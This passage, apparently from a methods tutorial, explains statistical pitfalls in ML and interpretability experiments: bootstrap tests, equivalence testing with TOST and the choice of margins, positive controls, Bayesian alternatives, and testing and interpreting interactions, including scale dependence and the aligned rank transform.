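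Even with many items, a bootstrap can fail when an outcome is rare. If none of a model's 50 answers is misaligned, every resample also contains none, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found substantial coverage problems with percentile intervals for proportions and recommends adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling. In its simulations, this gave acceptable coverage at every sample size and true proportion.

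### Testing the resamples against each other

Some researchers run a significance test on the bootstrap results themselves. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning*, evaluated a system that edits images to evoke a chosen emotion. They resampled the data 5,000 times to get a distribution of bootstrap means for each condition, then used Welch's test "to assess statistical differences between two bootstrapped distributions". This counts each of the 5,000 bootstrap means as a new observation, although they were all calculated from the same data.

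The standard deviation of the bootstrap means is already an estimate of the standard error. Welch's test divides their variance by the number of values again, so with B bootstrap means per condition, the statistic is about

t = √B × (observed difference)/(bootstrap standard error).

It grows with the square root of B, and the researcher can choose B freely. Here is what she would typically get at checkpoint B, where the proper Welch test gives p = 0.52:

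| Bootstrap means per condition | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 7.4 | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| 5,000 | 52 | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |

The bootstrap means come from resampling the sample itself, so the test only checks whether the two sample means differ. They are 1.4 and 1.3, so we already know they do. Even if the training data had no effect, two groups of six runs would have slightly different means, and with 5,000 resamples this procedure would give a significant result about 98% of the time.

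In one of Lin and Zhang's experiments, participants preferred their system's edit to a competitor's in 52.39% of the cases where both had succeeded in the same round. Chance would give 50%, and they report p < 0.001. The analysis included 35 participants with 20 images each, so there were at most 700 such choices. Even with 700 independent choices, the standard error would be 1.9 percentage points and p would be about 0.2. Their system may still be better, but this p-value is not evidence that it is. Lin and Zhang have published the raw data, so others can repeat the tests with each participant as the unit of analysis.

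Another shortcut is to report the share of resampled differences at or below zero as a p-value. At A, this share is zero, because every target run is above every control run, so every resampled difference is positive. An author who drew 10,000 resamples might write p < 0.0001, although an exact permutation test on the same twelve runs gives 0.0022. With two runs per group, this p-value would be zero or one in a third of experiments even if the data made no difference. Hesterberg considers bootstrap tests generally less accurate than permutation tests for comparing two groups. Where a permutation test doesn't fit the question, he suggests comparing the observed t statistic with the resampled values of t\*, which is equivalent to checking whether the bootstrap-t interval excludes zero.

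## When does a null result show that an effect is negligible?

The second claim from the invented experiment was that the target data have no effect at checkpoint B. The means there are 1.4 and 1.3, and Welch's test gives p = 0.52. This result does not show that the data made no difference, although many papers would conclude that it does. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.25 to 0.45, so the twelve runs are compatible with a difference of zero, but also with one of 0.4. Testing 0.4 instead of zero gives a p-value of about 0.08.

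With only two runs per group and the same means and variances, even the difference of 1.0 at checkpoint A would have a p-value of about 0.2. If p > 0.05 counted as evidence of no effect, researchers could produce that evidence by training fewer models.

An experiment can show that a difference is smaller than some amount the researcher considers negligible, called the equivalence margin, δ, but it can't show that the difference is exactly zero. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, traces the idea of testing against such a margin to Hodges and Lehmann in 1954. The usual test, TOST (two one-sided tests), comes from pharmaceutical research.

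### Two one-sided tests

TOST swaps the roles of the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that the true difference Δ is at least as large as the margin, in one direction or the other:

Δ ≤ −δ or Δ ≥ δ.

The researcher tests each half with Welch's statistic, measuring the distance from the margin instead of from zero:

t₁ = (d + δ)/SE and t₂ = (d − δ)/SE,

where d is the observed difference and SE is Welch's standard error. Let q be the 95th percentile of the t-distribution with Welch's degrees of freedom. She rejects the first half if t₁ is above q and the second half if t₂ is below −q. She claims equivalence only if she rejects both, so the p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two.

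She can run both tests at the full 5% level. The true difference can't be beyond both margins at once, so she can falsely claim equivalence only by wrongly rejecting the one null hypothesis that is true. The probability of that is at most 5% if Welch's assumptions hold.

Rearranging the two conditions gives

d − q × SE > −δ and d + q × SE < δ.

This means that the interval from d − q × SE to d + q × SE lies entirely inside the margin. It is a 90% interval because it leaves out 5% on each side.

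At B, the standard error is 0.148 with about 6.7 degrees of freedom, so q is 1.91 and the 90% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.38. Here are the tests for two possible margins:

| Margin δ | t₁ | p | t₂ | p | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.05 | 0.003 | −2.70 | 0.016 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 2.70 | 0.016 | −1.35 | 0.11 | Not shown |

If the researcher fixed δ = 0.5 in advance, she can claim that the target data change the projection at B by less than 0.5, but she can't make the corresponding claim if she fixed 0.3. With this standard error, she was unlikely to succeed at 0.3, because the observed difference would have had to be within 0.02 of zero. With a margin of 0.28 or less, the test would have failed even if the two means were identical, so the number of runs limits how small a margin she can use.

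A small experiment can wrongly report equivalence when an effect is large but rare. Suppose the target data at B raised the projection by 12 with one seed in twenty, and otherwise produced models like the control runs. The true mean difference would be 0.6, which is beyond the margin of 0.5. But about three quarters of experiments with six target runs would contain no model with the raised projection, and nearly all of those experiments would report equivalence.

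### Combining the two tests

A difference test and an equivalence test can both be significant, or neither, so there are four possible outcomes:

| Difference test | Equivalence test | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Not significant | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter | A, δ = 0.5 |
| Not significant | Significant | Any effect is smaller than the margin | B, δ = 0.5 |
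| Significant | Significant | There is an effect, but it is smaller than the margin | Mood study, 200 per group |
| Not significant | Not significant | The data are inconclusive | B, δ = 0.3 |

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an invented example in which researchers want to show that a task designed to tire people doesn't also change their mood by half a point or more. With 15 people per group, the difference in mood is −0.32 (p = 0.42), but the 90% interval extends from −0.99 to 0.35, so a difference of −0.6 is still plausible even though the observed one is inside the half-point margin. With 200 people per group and the same means, the difference test gives p = 0.003 and the equivalence test gives p = 0.048, so the task does change mood, but by less than half a point.

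### Justifying the margin

A projection has no natural unit, so the number alone doesn't show whether 0.3 is large. One solution is to compare it with the effect of a known intervention. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether models that had followed a misleading hint use it again when they explain their answers. The hint was a sentence in the prompt saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, and it made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often.

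Eftekharizadeh edited the activations along a direction that encoded the hint, and measured how far this moved the model's prediction of the first token of its explanation. A movement of 1 is the amount caused by actually changing the option named in the hint. For a control direction's effect to count as negligible, its 95% interval had to lie within ±0.10, a margin fixed before analysing the test data. This margin is easy to interpret because it is a tenth of the effect of changing the hint itself. Every control direction met the criterion.

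However, the largest effect of any hint direction in these tests was 0.0028, and the margin was more than thirty times as wide. In the model with that effect, a control direction fitted to scrambled labels had an effect 61% to 76% as large, which still counted as practically zero. Eftekharizadeh detected the problem with a separate test of the ratio between the two effects. A fraction of a known effect is a suitable margin only if any smaller effect would be unimportant for the claim.

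A researcher can also base the margin on the variation between runs. If changing the data moves the projection less than changing the seed usually does, someone who trains a single model will hardly notice the difference. The same shift could still matter to someone who trains hundreds of models and cares about the average. This margin may be too narrow for a small experiment. The control runs at B have a standard deviation of 0.14, and six runs per group are too few to establish equivalence within that margin.

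If the internal measurement matters because of what it implies about behaviour, the most convincing margin is one based on behaviour. Before fine-tuning, the researcher could steer models from checkpoint B along φ and measure how far the projection must move before their answers change noticeably. If shifts below 0.5 had no effect she cared about, δ = 0.5 would have a clear meaning. This assumes that a shift caused by training affects the answers in the same way as a steered shift of the same size. Training may also change other parts of the model, so she should measure the fine-tuned models' behaviour too.

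### Margins taken from the data

If a researcher calculates the 90% interval first, sees that it ends at 0.38, and then sets the margin δ to 0.4, the test will pass. But any experiment, however noisy, would pass if its margin were chosen to fit its own interval. The interval still supports her claim that the difference is below 0.4, but she has no independent reason to call 0.4 negligible. If she didn't fix a margin in advance, she should report the interval and let readers judge whether the difference is negligible.

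Margins in units of the sample's own standard deviation have a similar problem. A researcher might treat differences below two standard deviations as negligible. At B, that margin is 0.67 if she calculates the standard deviation from the target runs, 0.51 if she uses the average variance of both groups, and 0.28 if she uses the control runs. She would find equivalence with the first two margins but not with the third.

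Such a margin also widens as the measurement gets noisier. If she used fewer prompts, the run means would vary more, so she would accept a larger difference in projection as negligible. With six runs per group, the standard deviation is also uncertain by about a fifth, which the ordinary TOST formula does not account for. She can avoid these problems by taking the standard deviation from earlier runs and converting the margin to a fixed number before the experiment.

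### Equivalence between training methods

Ternovtsii and Bilak used TOST to argue that their five ways of routing tokens produce equally good language models. With a margin of 0.03 in loss, all ten pairs were equivalent, but with a margin of 0.02 only five were. The largest difference was −0.023, and its 90% interval ended at −0.030, on the margin. When they resampled the text in blocks of five batches, to allow for similarity between neighbouring batches, this interval reached −0.031, outside the margin, but they still list the pair as equivalent.

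These intervals come from resampling text, so they don't cover variation between runs. A reader can repeat the test with runs as the unit by taking logarithms of the fifteen reported perplexities (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). With three runs per method, all ten 90% intervals from Welch's TOST lie within ±0.03, and the most extreme limit is −0.025. The conclusion therefore also holds with runs as the unit, but it depends heavily on the assumption of normality because the tests have only two to four degrees of freedom.

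Ternovtsii and Bilak also included a case that should fail, a standard linear router with 5.3 times as many routing parameters. Its loss was 0.033 lower than that of the best of the five methods, and it failed the equivalence test as expected. Such a case can reveal a test that finds everything equivalent, but here it was a weak check, because they justify the margin partly by noting that it is smaller than this 0.033 gap. An observed difference outside the margin can never pass TOST, so a margin below 0.033 guaranteed that the linear router would fail.

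Failing the test also doesn't show that the linear router differs by more than the margin. The whole interval would have to lie below −0.03 to show that, but it runs from −0.041 to −0.025.

Equivalence on one outcome doesn't imply equivalence on another. The same study compared three of the routing methods on three question-answering benchmarks, with a margin of two percentage points, and only one of the nine comparisons passed the equivalence test. The models were too small to perform much better than chance, so these results are mostly inconclusive.

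Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, applied TOST to just three runs per condition. They tested whether a prompt encouraging longer reasoning would help language models solve puzzles that require keeping track of a long series of changes. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points across twelve models, and TOST indicated equivalence within 5 points, but they describe the claim only as suggestive.

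Their main reason is that the three runs repeated the same model at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. The runs differ only through small numerical variations in the hardware and servers, so their spread doesn't measure how much the result would vary with other puzzles. Each condition had 5,000 puzzles, and comparing the outcomes puzzle by puzzle would have been a better test, but Guo and colleagues hadn't kept a record of which results in the two conditions came from the same puzzle.

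Guo and colleagues also worry about the 5-point margin, because it equals the smallest gain from fine-tuning that they would expect under a rival explanation of the models' errors. They consider the equivalence result compatible with an effect of that size. This concern seems overstated, because a successful TOST rejects effects of 5 points or more. For the prompt itself, they take the rival explanation to predict a gain of over 10 points. The choice of runs is a more serious weakness than the margin.

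### Outcomes that can't register a small change

An interval of [0, 0] fits inside any equivalence margin, but it may not show equivalence if the outcome changes only in steps. In the hint experiment, Eftekharizadeh also let the models write out their explanations. They used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, so an edit changes the text only if it changes which token is most likely. In one model, 1,126 of 1,164 measured effects on the text were exactly zero. Eftekharizadeh attributes an interval of [0, 0] in these data to quantisation (an outcome that changes only in steps) and doesn't treat it as equivalence.

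Token probabilities can shift without changing the text, so the study tests equivalence only on those probabilities. A much larger edit did change the text, which showed that the intervention could work, but not that the smaller edits used in the experiment could have changed the text.

The researcher can have the same problem if she counts how many answers change after fine-tuning. Before interpreting a count of zero, she should find out how far the projection must shift to change any answer.

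### Positive controls

We learn little from a null result if the method couldn't have detected the effect. A positive control tests whether it could by applying the same method to a case with a known effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a positive control to support a null result about circuits. The researchers gave Pythia models a copying task with rare or common tokens, and extracted a circuit for each of several ranges of token frequency. The circuits contained different connections, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the circuits performed different computations.

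One of their tests patched activations from an example in one frequency range into an example from another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the patched-in example at least 94% of the time. Patching between examples in the same range gave rates within 0.4 percentage points of these. A method that always succeeded would also produce this pattern, so they repeated the patching at every layer. In the first three layers, the output never followed the patched-in example, which shows that the method can fail.

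As a control for the whole procedure, they trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another that it should answer from a memorised list. Ablations first confirmed that six trained models used different components for the two rules. The circuit analysis then found the expected differences in both structure and function.

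This control involves a large difference, so it doesn't show that the method would detect a small one. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their main test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and a lower chance of detecting smaller advantages.

They did find that connections selected for one frequency range improved accuracy slightly more on that range than on the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. They attribute this advantage to their ablation method, partly because it was not significant when they replaced activations with averages instead. But in the three largest models, the estimated advantage with averages was larger than before, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, so those results are inconclusive and don't show that the advantage disappeared. When they replaced activations with zeros, the advantage was at most 1.2 points, but the larger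 models then performed close to chance, which leaves little room for a difference.

The researcher needs a positive control at B because φ may fit the concept less well there. She could compare prompts that involve the concept with matched prompts that don't, and check that the projection differs between the two sets in models from B as it does in models from A. Steering along φ wouldn't work as a control, because adding φ to the activations raises the projection automatically. If the projection at B barely responded to the concept, equivalence within 0.5 would be evidence about φ rather than the training data.

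### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayes factor compares the probability of the data under two hypotheses. The first is usually that the difference is exactly zero. The second is that it comes from a prior distribution, which describes how large the difference would probably be if there were one. For B, a simple prior is a normal distribution centred on zero. Treating the standard error of 0.148 as known, the Bayes factor in favour of zero depends on the spread of that prior:

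| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor in favour of zero |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 5.0 | 27 |

A Bayes factor can support the null hypothesis, and a value near 1 indicates that the data are inconclusive. The researcher has to choose a prior instead of a margin, and the table shows how much that choice matters. A very wide prior gives most of its weight to huge differences, so zero fits an observed difference of 0.1 better than the alternative does. A difference of exactly zero is also implausible here, since two different data sets will nearly always produce slightly different models. With enough runs, the Bayes factor would reject zero because of a difference too small to matter.

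Like TOST, a region of practical equivalence, a term that *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* credits to Kruschke, uses a margin. The researcher combines the data with a prior and calculates the probability that the difference lies within ±δ. With a flat prior, which favours no value over another, that probability at B is roughly 98% for δ = 0.5 and 87% for δ = 0.3. Many readers wrongly interpret a p-value as this kind of probability. The method can also use earlier experiments to estimate how much runs vary, which is valuable when there are only six runs per group.

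The drawback is that a prior centred on zero can account for most of the probability that the effect is negligible. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 puts 87% of its probability within ±0.3 before the experiment. Adding the data from B raises this to about 97%, although TOST doesn't establish equivalence at that margin with the same data. The method also doesn't guarantee a limit on how often it wrongly finds equivalence, so papers that use it should report the result under several priors.

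### Rank and bootstrap versions

TOST can use the Mann-Whitney test in place of Welch's. The researcher subtracts δ from every target projection and tests whether the results tend to be lower than the control projections. Then she adds δ to the original target projections and tests whether the results tend to be higher than the control projections. At B, the larger of the two exact p-values is 0.019 for δ = 0.5 and about 0.13 for δ = 0.3, close to the results from Welch's test.

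This version doesn't assume normality, but it assumes that the two distributions differ only by a shift. The unequal spreads at B make that doubtful. With three runs per group, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, so she could establish equivalence at the 5% level only if the groups were completely separated in both shifted comparisons.

She could also set a margin for the probability of superiority. If she uses the Brunner-Munzel standard error, she doesn't have to assume a shift. But the simplest 90% interval at B runs from 0.20 to 0.96, and only a margin that allowed almost any probability would contain it, so this approach needs many more runs.

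A bootstrap version of the test checks whether a 90% bootstrap interval lies inside the margin. It works for quantities without a standard error formula, but with few runs the percentile interval is too narrow and leads to too many false claims of equivalence. At B, the percentile interval would run from about −0.12 to 0.32. With a margin of 0.35, this interval would support a claim of equivalence, but Welch's interval, which ends at 0.38, would not.

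## What does an interaction between two factors show?

The third claim from the invented experiment was that the effect of the target data depends on the checkpoint. The target data raised the mean projection by 1.0 at A and by 0.1 at B. To learn whether the true effects differ, the researcher has to test the 0.9 difference between these estimates, because the separate tests at A and B don't compare the two effects.

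### Main effects, simple effects and the interaction contrast

The effect of the data at one checkpoint is a simple effect. The experiment has two of them, 1.0 at A and 0.1 at B. Their average, 0.55, is the main effect of the data, and their difference is the interaction contrast:

(2.5 − 1.5) − (1.4 − 1.3) = 0.9.

The researcher could also compare the checkpoints first. Models from A exceed models from B by 1.1 with the target data and by 0.2 with the control data, and these effects also differ by 0.9. The contrast is the same in either order, so it can't show whether the checkpoint changes the effect of the data or the data change the effect of the checkpoint.

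A main effect can mislead when there is an interaction. Here the main effect is the average, 0.55, which is about half the effect at A and more than five times the effect at B, so it doesn't describe the effect at either checkpoint.

Regression software estimates the same quantities, but the coefficients depend on how it codes the factor levels. If control data and checkpoint B are coded 0, and target data and checkpoint A are coded 1, the coefficient for the data is the simple effect at B, 0.1, though many people read it as the main effect. With codes of −1 and +1, the coefficient for the data is 0.275 (half the main effect), and the interaction coefficient is 0.225 (a quarter of the contrast). The p-value for the interaction is the same with both codings.

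### Significant at A, not significant at B

Welch's test gives p = 0.004 at A and p = 0.52 at B. These two results alone don't show that the effect depends on the checkpoint, though many papers would conclude that it does. If all six target projections at A had been 0.45 lower, the effect there would be 0.55 and still significant (p = 0.04), and the effect at B would still be non-significant. But the contrast between the two effects would be 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 1.03 (p = 0.11), so the data would be compatible with the same effect at both checkpoints.

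Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, described this mistake after seeing it in a political scientist's talk and a psychologist's paper. Gelman and Stern (2006) made the argument in a journal article, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. It applies even when the p-values are much further apart than 0.049 and 0.051. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) uses the example of two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Their estimates are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, a gap of 1.53. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each estimate, so the difference is only 1.08 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.28.

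Mixed results like these are common even when there is no interaction. If the target data have the same true effect at both checkpoints, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting it, half of all experiments will have exactly one significant test. The mistake can also hide an interaction. If two effects are each 1.5 standard errors from zero in opposite directions, neither is significant, but the difference between them has p = 0.03, assuming large samples and equal standard errors.

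Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, counted how often published papers compare the significance levels of two effects instead of testing the difference between them. They read 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 with a comparison where this error could arise. Of these, 78 reported a test of the difference, and 79 made the error at least once. In about a third of the cases of the error, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have been significant. In the rest, they couldn't tell. They also checked 120 articles in cellular and molecular neuroscience and found that at least 25 made the error and none used the correct test.

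One form of the error that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe is claiming that an effect is specific to one brain area because it was significant there and not in the others. The equivalent in interpretability would be to ablate several attention heads, find a significant drop in accuracy for just one, and conclude that only this head contributes to the task. That conclusion would require evidence that the head's effect is larger than those of the other heads.

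Comparing confidence intervals by eye is a poor substitute for a test. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the combined width of two separate intervals is usually about 40% larger than the width of an interval for the difference, so a reader who requires the intervals to separate will miss many real differences. In the invented data, the interval at B ends at 0.45 and the one at A starts at 0.47, so they barely separate even though the contrast is 3.5 standard errors from zero.

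### Testing the contrast

The four cells contain different runs, so the variances of their means add. The squared standard error of the contrast is the sum of s²/n over the four cells:

SE² = (0.256 + 0.020 + 0.112 + 0.020)/6 = 0.068.

The standard error is 0.261, and t = 0.9/0.261 = 3.45. The Welch-Satterthwaite formula extends to four cells in the obvious way:

ν = (Σ s²/n)² / Σ[(s²/n)²/(n − 1)].

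This gives 10.6 degrees of freedom, a 95% interval from 0.32 to 1.48, and p = 0.006. The researcher can conclude that the target data raise the mean projection more at A than at B, but the size of the difference is still very uncertain.

Most software tests interactions with analysis of variance (ANOVA), which assumes that all four cells have the same variance and pools them to estimate it. With equal numbers of runs, pooling leaves the standard error of the contrast unchanged but raises the degrees of freedom to 20, which narrows the interval to 0.36 to 1.44 and lowers p to 0.0025. Pooling affects the simple effects more, because it gives both a standard error of 0.184, which is too small at A (Welch's is 0.214) and too large at B (0.148).

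Pooling the variances is worse when the cells have unequal numbers of runs, as with Student's t-test. If the researcher had only three target runs at A and seven runs in each of the other cells, with the same four variances, the standard error of the contrast would be 0.33 by Welch's method and 0.23 by ANOVA.

Sometimes one factor varies within runs. Suppose the researcher ablates φ in all twelve runs at A to see whether this changes the output more in the target runs than in the control runs. Each run then provides a value before the ablation and one after, so the four cells aren't independent and the formula above doesn't apply. To test the interaction, she should calculate each run's change, then use Welch's test to compare the six changes from target runs with the six from control runs. A reader can't judge the interaction from error bars on the four means because, as Nieuwenhuis and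 colleagues point out, such bars don't account for the correlation between repeated measurements.

### Claiming that there is no interaction

A researcher may also want to claim that an effect is the same in two settings. A non-significant contrast doesn't support this, so she needs TOST again, with the contrast and its standard error in place of the simple difference. Here the 90% interval runs from 0.43 to 1.37, so she can't claim equivalence. An experiment of this size is much better at finding a large interaction than at ruling out a moderate one. Even around an observed contrast near zero, the interval would have extended 0.47 to each side, so with a margin of 0.5, the contrast would have had to fall within 0.03 of zero.

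Equivalence tests that place two effects within a margin of zero don't show that the interaction, the difference between those effects, is within the same margin. If the effects at A and B both lie within ±0.5, one could be 0.4 and the other −0.4, a difference of 0.8. The tests show only that the difference is less than 1.0 in size.

But an equivalence test can help establish an interaction. At B, TOST showed that the effect is below 0.5. At A, a one-sided Welch test of whether the effect is above 0.5 gives p = 0.03. Together these results imply that the effect is larger at A. A significant effect at A and a nonsignificant one at B would not be enough to imply this. Both tests must use the same value, here 0.5, and she must have fixed it beforehand. Testing the contrast directly is simpler and usually more powerful.

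### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose control and target data give mean scores of 1 and 2 at one checkpoint, and 3 and 6 at another. The effect is 1 at the first checkpoint and 3 at the second, so the interaction contrast is 2. On a logarithmic scale, the effect is log 2 at both checkpoints, so the contrast is zero. Both results are correct because the target data raise the score by different amounts but double it each time.

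*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) uses a 100 km drive as an example. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The two changes therefore show an interaction when measured in travel time, but not when measured in speed.

When the outcome stands for something the researcher can't observe directly, an interaction in the outcome may not hold for the unobserved quantity. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, discussed memory experiments that measure the probability of a correct answer to learn about the quality of the stored information. Probability rises with quality, but nobody knows the exact curve. In his example, recall drops more between two times in one condition than in another. Depending on the curve, the same four probabilities can imply that the loss of information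 is greater in that condition, equal in both, or greater in the other.

An interaction is removable if some monotone rescaling (one that keeps all values in the same order) makes the contrast zero. Loftus showed that a crossover interaction, in which a factor's effect changes direction, can't be removed this way. For instance, if the target data raise the score at checkpoint A and lower it at checkpoint B, no monotone rescaling can give those two effects the same sign. The researcher has to check both factors for a change of direction, because the target data may raise the score at both checkpoints while the ranking of the checkpoints still reverses between the two data sets.

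The interaction in the invented example is removable, because the target data raise the projection at both checkpoints and A is higher than B with both data sets. The main effects also show this. The simple effects are 0.55 ± 0.45 for the data and 0.65 ± 0.45 for the checkpoint, where the first number is the main effect and 0.45 is half the interaction contrast. A factor's effect can change sign only if half the contrast is larger than its main effect, and here it is smaller than both main effects. The interaction is therefore the smallest of the three effects, and *Buy three but get only two* states in its title that the smallest effect in a two-by-two ANOVA is always uninterpretable.

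An interaction can be removable even if no reasonable rescaling would remove it. Taking logarithms of the four means reduces the effects to 0.51 at A and 0.07 at B, which are still unequal. A power transformation would make them equal only if it replaced each mean x with about −1/x^6.5, a scale nobody would choose for a projection.

Knowing only the general shape of the curve can also be enough to tell whether the interaction holds for the underlying quantity. Loftus showed that if the measurement levels off as the underlying quantity grows, an effect that is larger at the high end must be larger in the underlying quantity too. In the invented data, A has both the higher projections and the larger effect. So if the projection levels off as the concept gets stronger, the interaction also holds for the strength of the concept, but it may not if the projection grows faster and faster.

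Multiplying every projection by the same constant, or adding the same constant to each, does not change any conclusion about the interaction. But the scale may differ between checkpoints. If activation vectors are twice as long in models from A, the same rotation towards φ will produce twice the change in projection. The researcher should compare the lengths and, if they differ, repeat the analysis using the cosine between the activations and φ instead of the projection.

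Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction with "an effect at A and none at B" borderline between the two types, because no order-preserving rescaling can make an effect of exactly zero equal to a positive one. The researcher can't use this argument, because she has shown only that the effect at B is below 0.5, not that it is exactly zero.

The guarantee for crossovers also applies only to rescaling the four means. Rescaling each run before averaging can change even the order of two means. In an earlier example, the target data gave the higher mean only because one seed in five produced a very high projection, so a scale that compresses large values enough would reverse the order.

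Few researchers seem to know about removable interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues surveyed 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four recognised that a removable interaction depended on the scale. They also classified 66 significant two-by-two interactions from a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, and only four were clearly or probably crossovers.

### Probabilities, logits and patching scores

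Suppose some training data raise the probability of a correct answer from 50% to 73% at one checkpoint and from 90% to 96% at another. The table shows the effect on three scales.

| Scale | From 50% to 73% | From 90% to 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | +0.99 | +0.98 |
| Log of the error rate, log(1 − p) | −0.62 | −0.92 |

The effect is larger at the first checkpoint when measured in probability, practically equal in log-odds, and larger at the second when measured as a proportional reduction in the error rate (46% at the first, 60% at the second). A researcher could report any of these patterns from the same results. If the claim is about how many more questions a model will get right, probability is the appropriate scale. If it is about a process inside the model, the researcher needs a reason to think that effects on that process are additive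 on the chosen scale.

Ceilings are an extreme case, because a model that already gets 98% right can improve by at most two percentage points. Almost any useful training data will therefore seem to work better on a weaker model. Converting to log-odds doesn't help when runs score 100%, because the log-odds are then infinite. A test of 50 prompts also can't distinguish a true accuracy of 99.5% from 99.9%. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that statistical tests have little power near the ceiling or near chance.

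A language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores to probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Researchers often use this logit difference as the outcome in patching experiments, partly because in most transformers each logit is a weighted sum of the entries in the final residual stream after normalisation. Two changes that add up in the normalised vector therefore also add up in the logit difference, but usually not in the probability. The earlier layers and the normalisation are nonlinear, so two changes can still interact in their effect on the logit difference.

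Patching results often come as a normalised score:

(patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted).

A normalised patching score divides the logit difference restored by patching a component's activations by the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If each condition has its own denominator, this division can create an interaction. Suppose patching restores 1.0 of the logit difference at both checkpoints, but the gap is 4 at A and 2 at B. The normalised scores are 0.25 and 0.50, so the effect of patching now differs between checkpoints. If patching restored 1.2 at A and 1.0 at B, the scores would be 0.30 and 0.50, which reverses the order. Dividing by different amounts isn't a single monotone rescaling, so even a crossover may appear or disappear. The researcher should report the numerators and denominators along with the scores.

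### Ranks and the aligned rank transform

When data don't look normal, researchers sometimes replace all the values by their ranks and run an ordinary ANOVA on those. Ranking preserves order but changes the distances, so it can remove an interaction like any other monotone rescaling. In the invented data, the 24 projections have these mean ranks:

| | Target data | Control data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
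| Checkpoint A | 21.3 | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Checkpoint B | 9.5 | 6.9 | 2.6 |

On the original scale, the effect at A is ten times the effect at B. When the data are converted to ranks, it is 3.5 times as large, because the target runs at A already hold most of the top ranks and ranking discards how far they are above the rest. The p-value for the interaction rises from 0.0025 to 0.10.

Ranking can also create an interaction when the noise differs between checkpoints. Suppose the target data raise the mean projection by exactly 1 at both checkpoints, with six runs per cell, and all the projections at A are higher than those at B. The runs at A hardly vary, so every target run there outranks every control run and the mean ranks differ by 6. The runs at B have a standard deviation of 1, so the target and control runs overlap and the expected difference in mean rank is only 3.1.

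The aligned rank transform (ART) is meant to solve this by removing the other effects before ranking. To test the interaction, the researcher takes each run's value, subtracts the average for its data set and the average for its checkpoint, and adds the overall average. The result is the estimated interaction plus the run's deviation from its cell's average. She ranks these aligned values, runs an ANOVA on the ranks and looks only at the interaction. Each main effect needs a separate alignment and ranking.

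Alignment can greatly change the order of the runs. The target run with a projection of 1.8 at A falls from rank 18 of 24 to rank 3 after alignment, because it is low for its cell. A control run at B with a projection of 1.1 moves from rank 2.5 to rank 14. The aligned ranks give p = 0.002 for the interaction.

Tsandilas and Casiez, in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, argue that researchers should stop using the method. It became popular largely because of a software package by Wobbrock and colleagues, who wrote in 2011 that the outcome could be continuous or ordinal and didn't have to be normally distributed. But the alignment step subtracts averages, so it assumes that effects add up on the original scale and that all cells have the same variance. If a factor multiplies the outcome, subtracting its average effect leaves part of that effect behind, which may appear as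 an interaction in the ANOVA on the ranks.

They demonstrate this on simulated completion times for twelve people who used three techniques on tasks of four difficulty levels. They drew the times from log-normal distributions in which difficulty had a strong effect, technique had no effect, and the two didn't interact. ART gave p = 0.0017 for the interaction. An ANOVA on the logarithms, the correct scale for these data, gave p = 0.10, and an ANOVA on the plain ranks gave p = 0.24.

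Some evidence supports ART. Simulations from the 1990s found that its false-positive rate stayed near 5% for several non-normal distributions, while the plain rank transform reached rates of up to 100% when the main effects were large. *The Aligned Rank Transform and discrete Variables* (Lüpsen, 2017) compared ART with the ordinary F-test and six nonparametric methods on outcomes with only a few possible values. As Tsandilas and Casiez report, however, ART's false-positive rate became very high on these outcomes, particularly with few levels and large samples, and Lüpsen concluded that nobody should use it for ratings on a short scale. A judge's scores for a model's answers would be this kind of data. Lüpsen's later simulations also found that ART produced too many false positives with skewed data and unequal variances.

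Tsandilas and Casiez prefer ordinary linear models and their generalisations. If a researcher wants a rank method, they suggest the inverse normal transform, which replaces each rank by the corresponding quantile of a normal distribution. They caution that it fails in some situations too, and that every method they tried has trouble testing interactions when both main effects are present. Applied to the invented data, the methods give quite different answers:

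| Test of the interaction | p |
|---|---|
| Contrast with Welch's degrees of freedom | 0.006 |
| Ordinary ANOVA | 0.0025 |
| ANOVA on ranks | 0.10 |
| ANOVA after the inverse normal transform | 0.06 |
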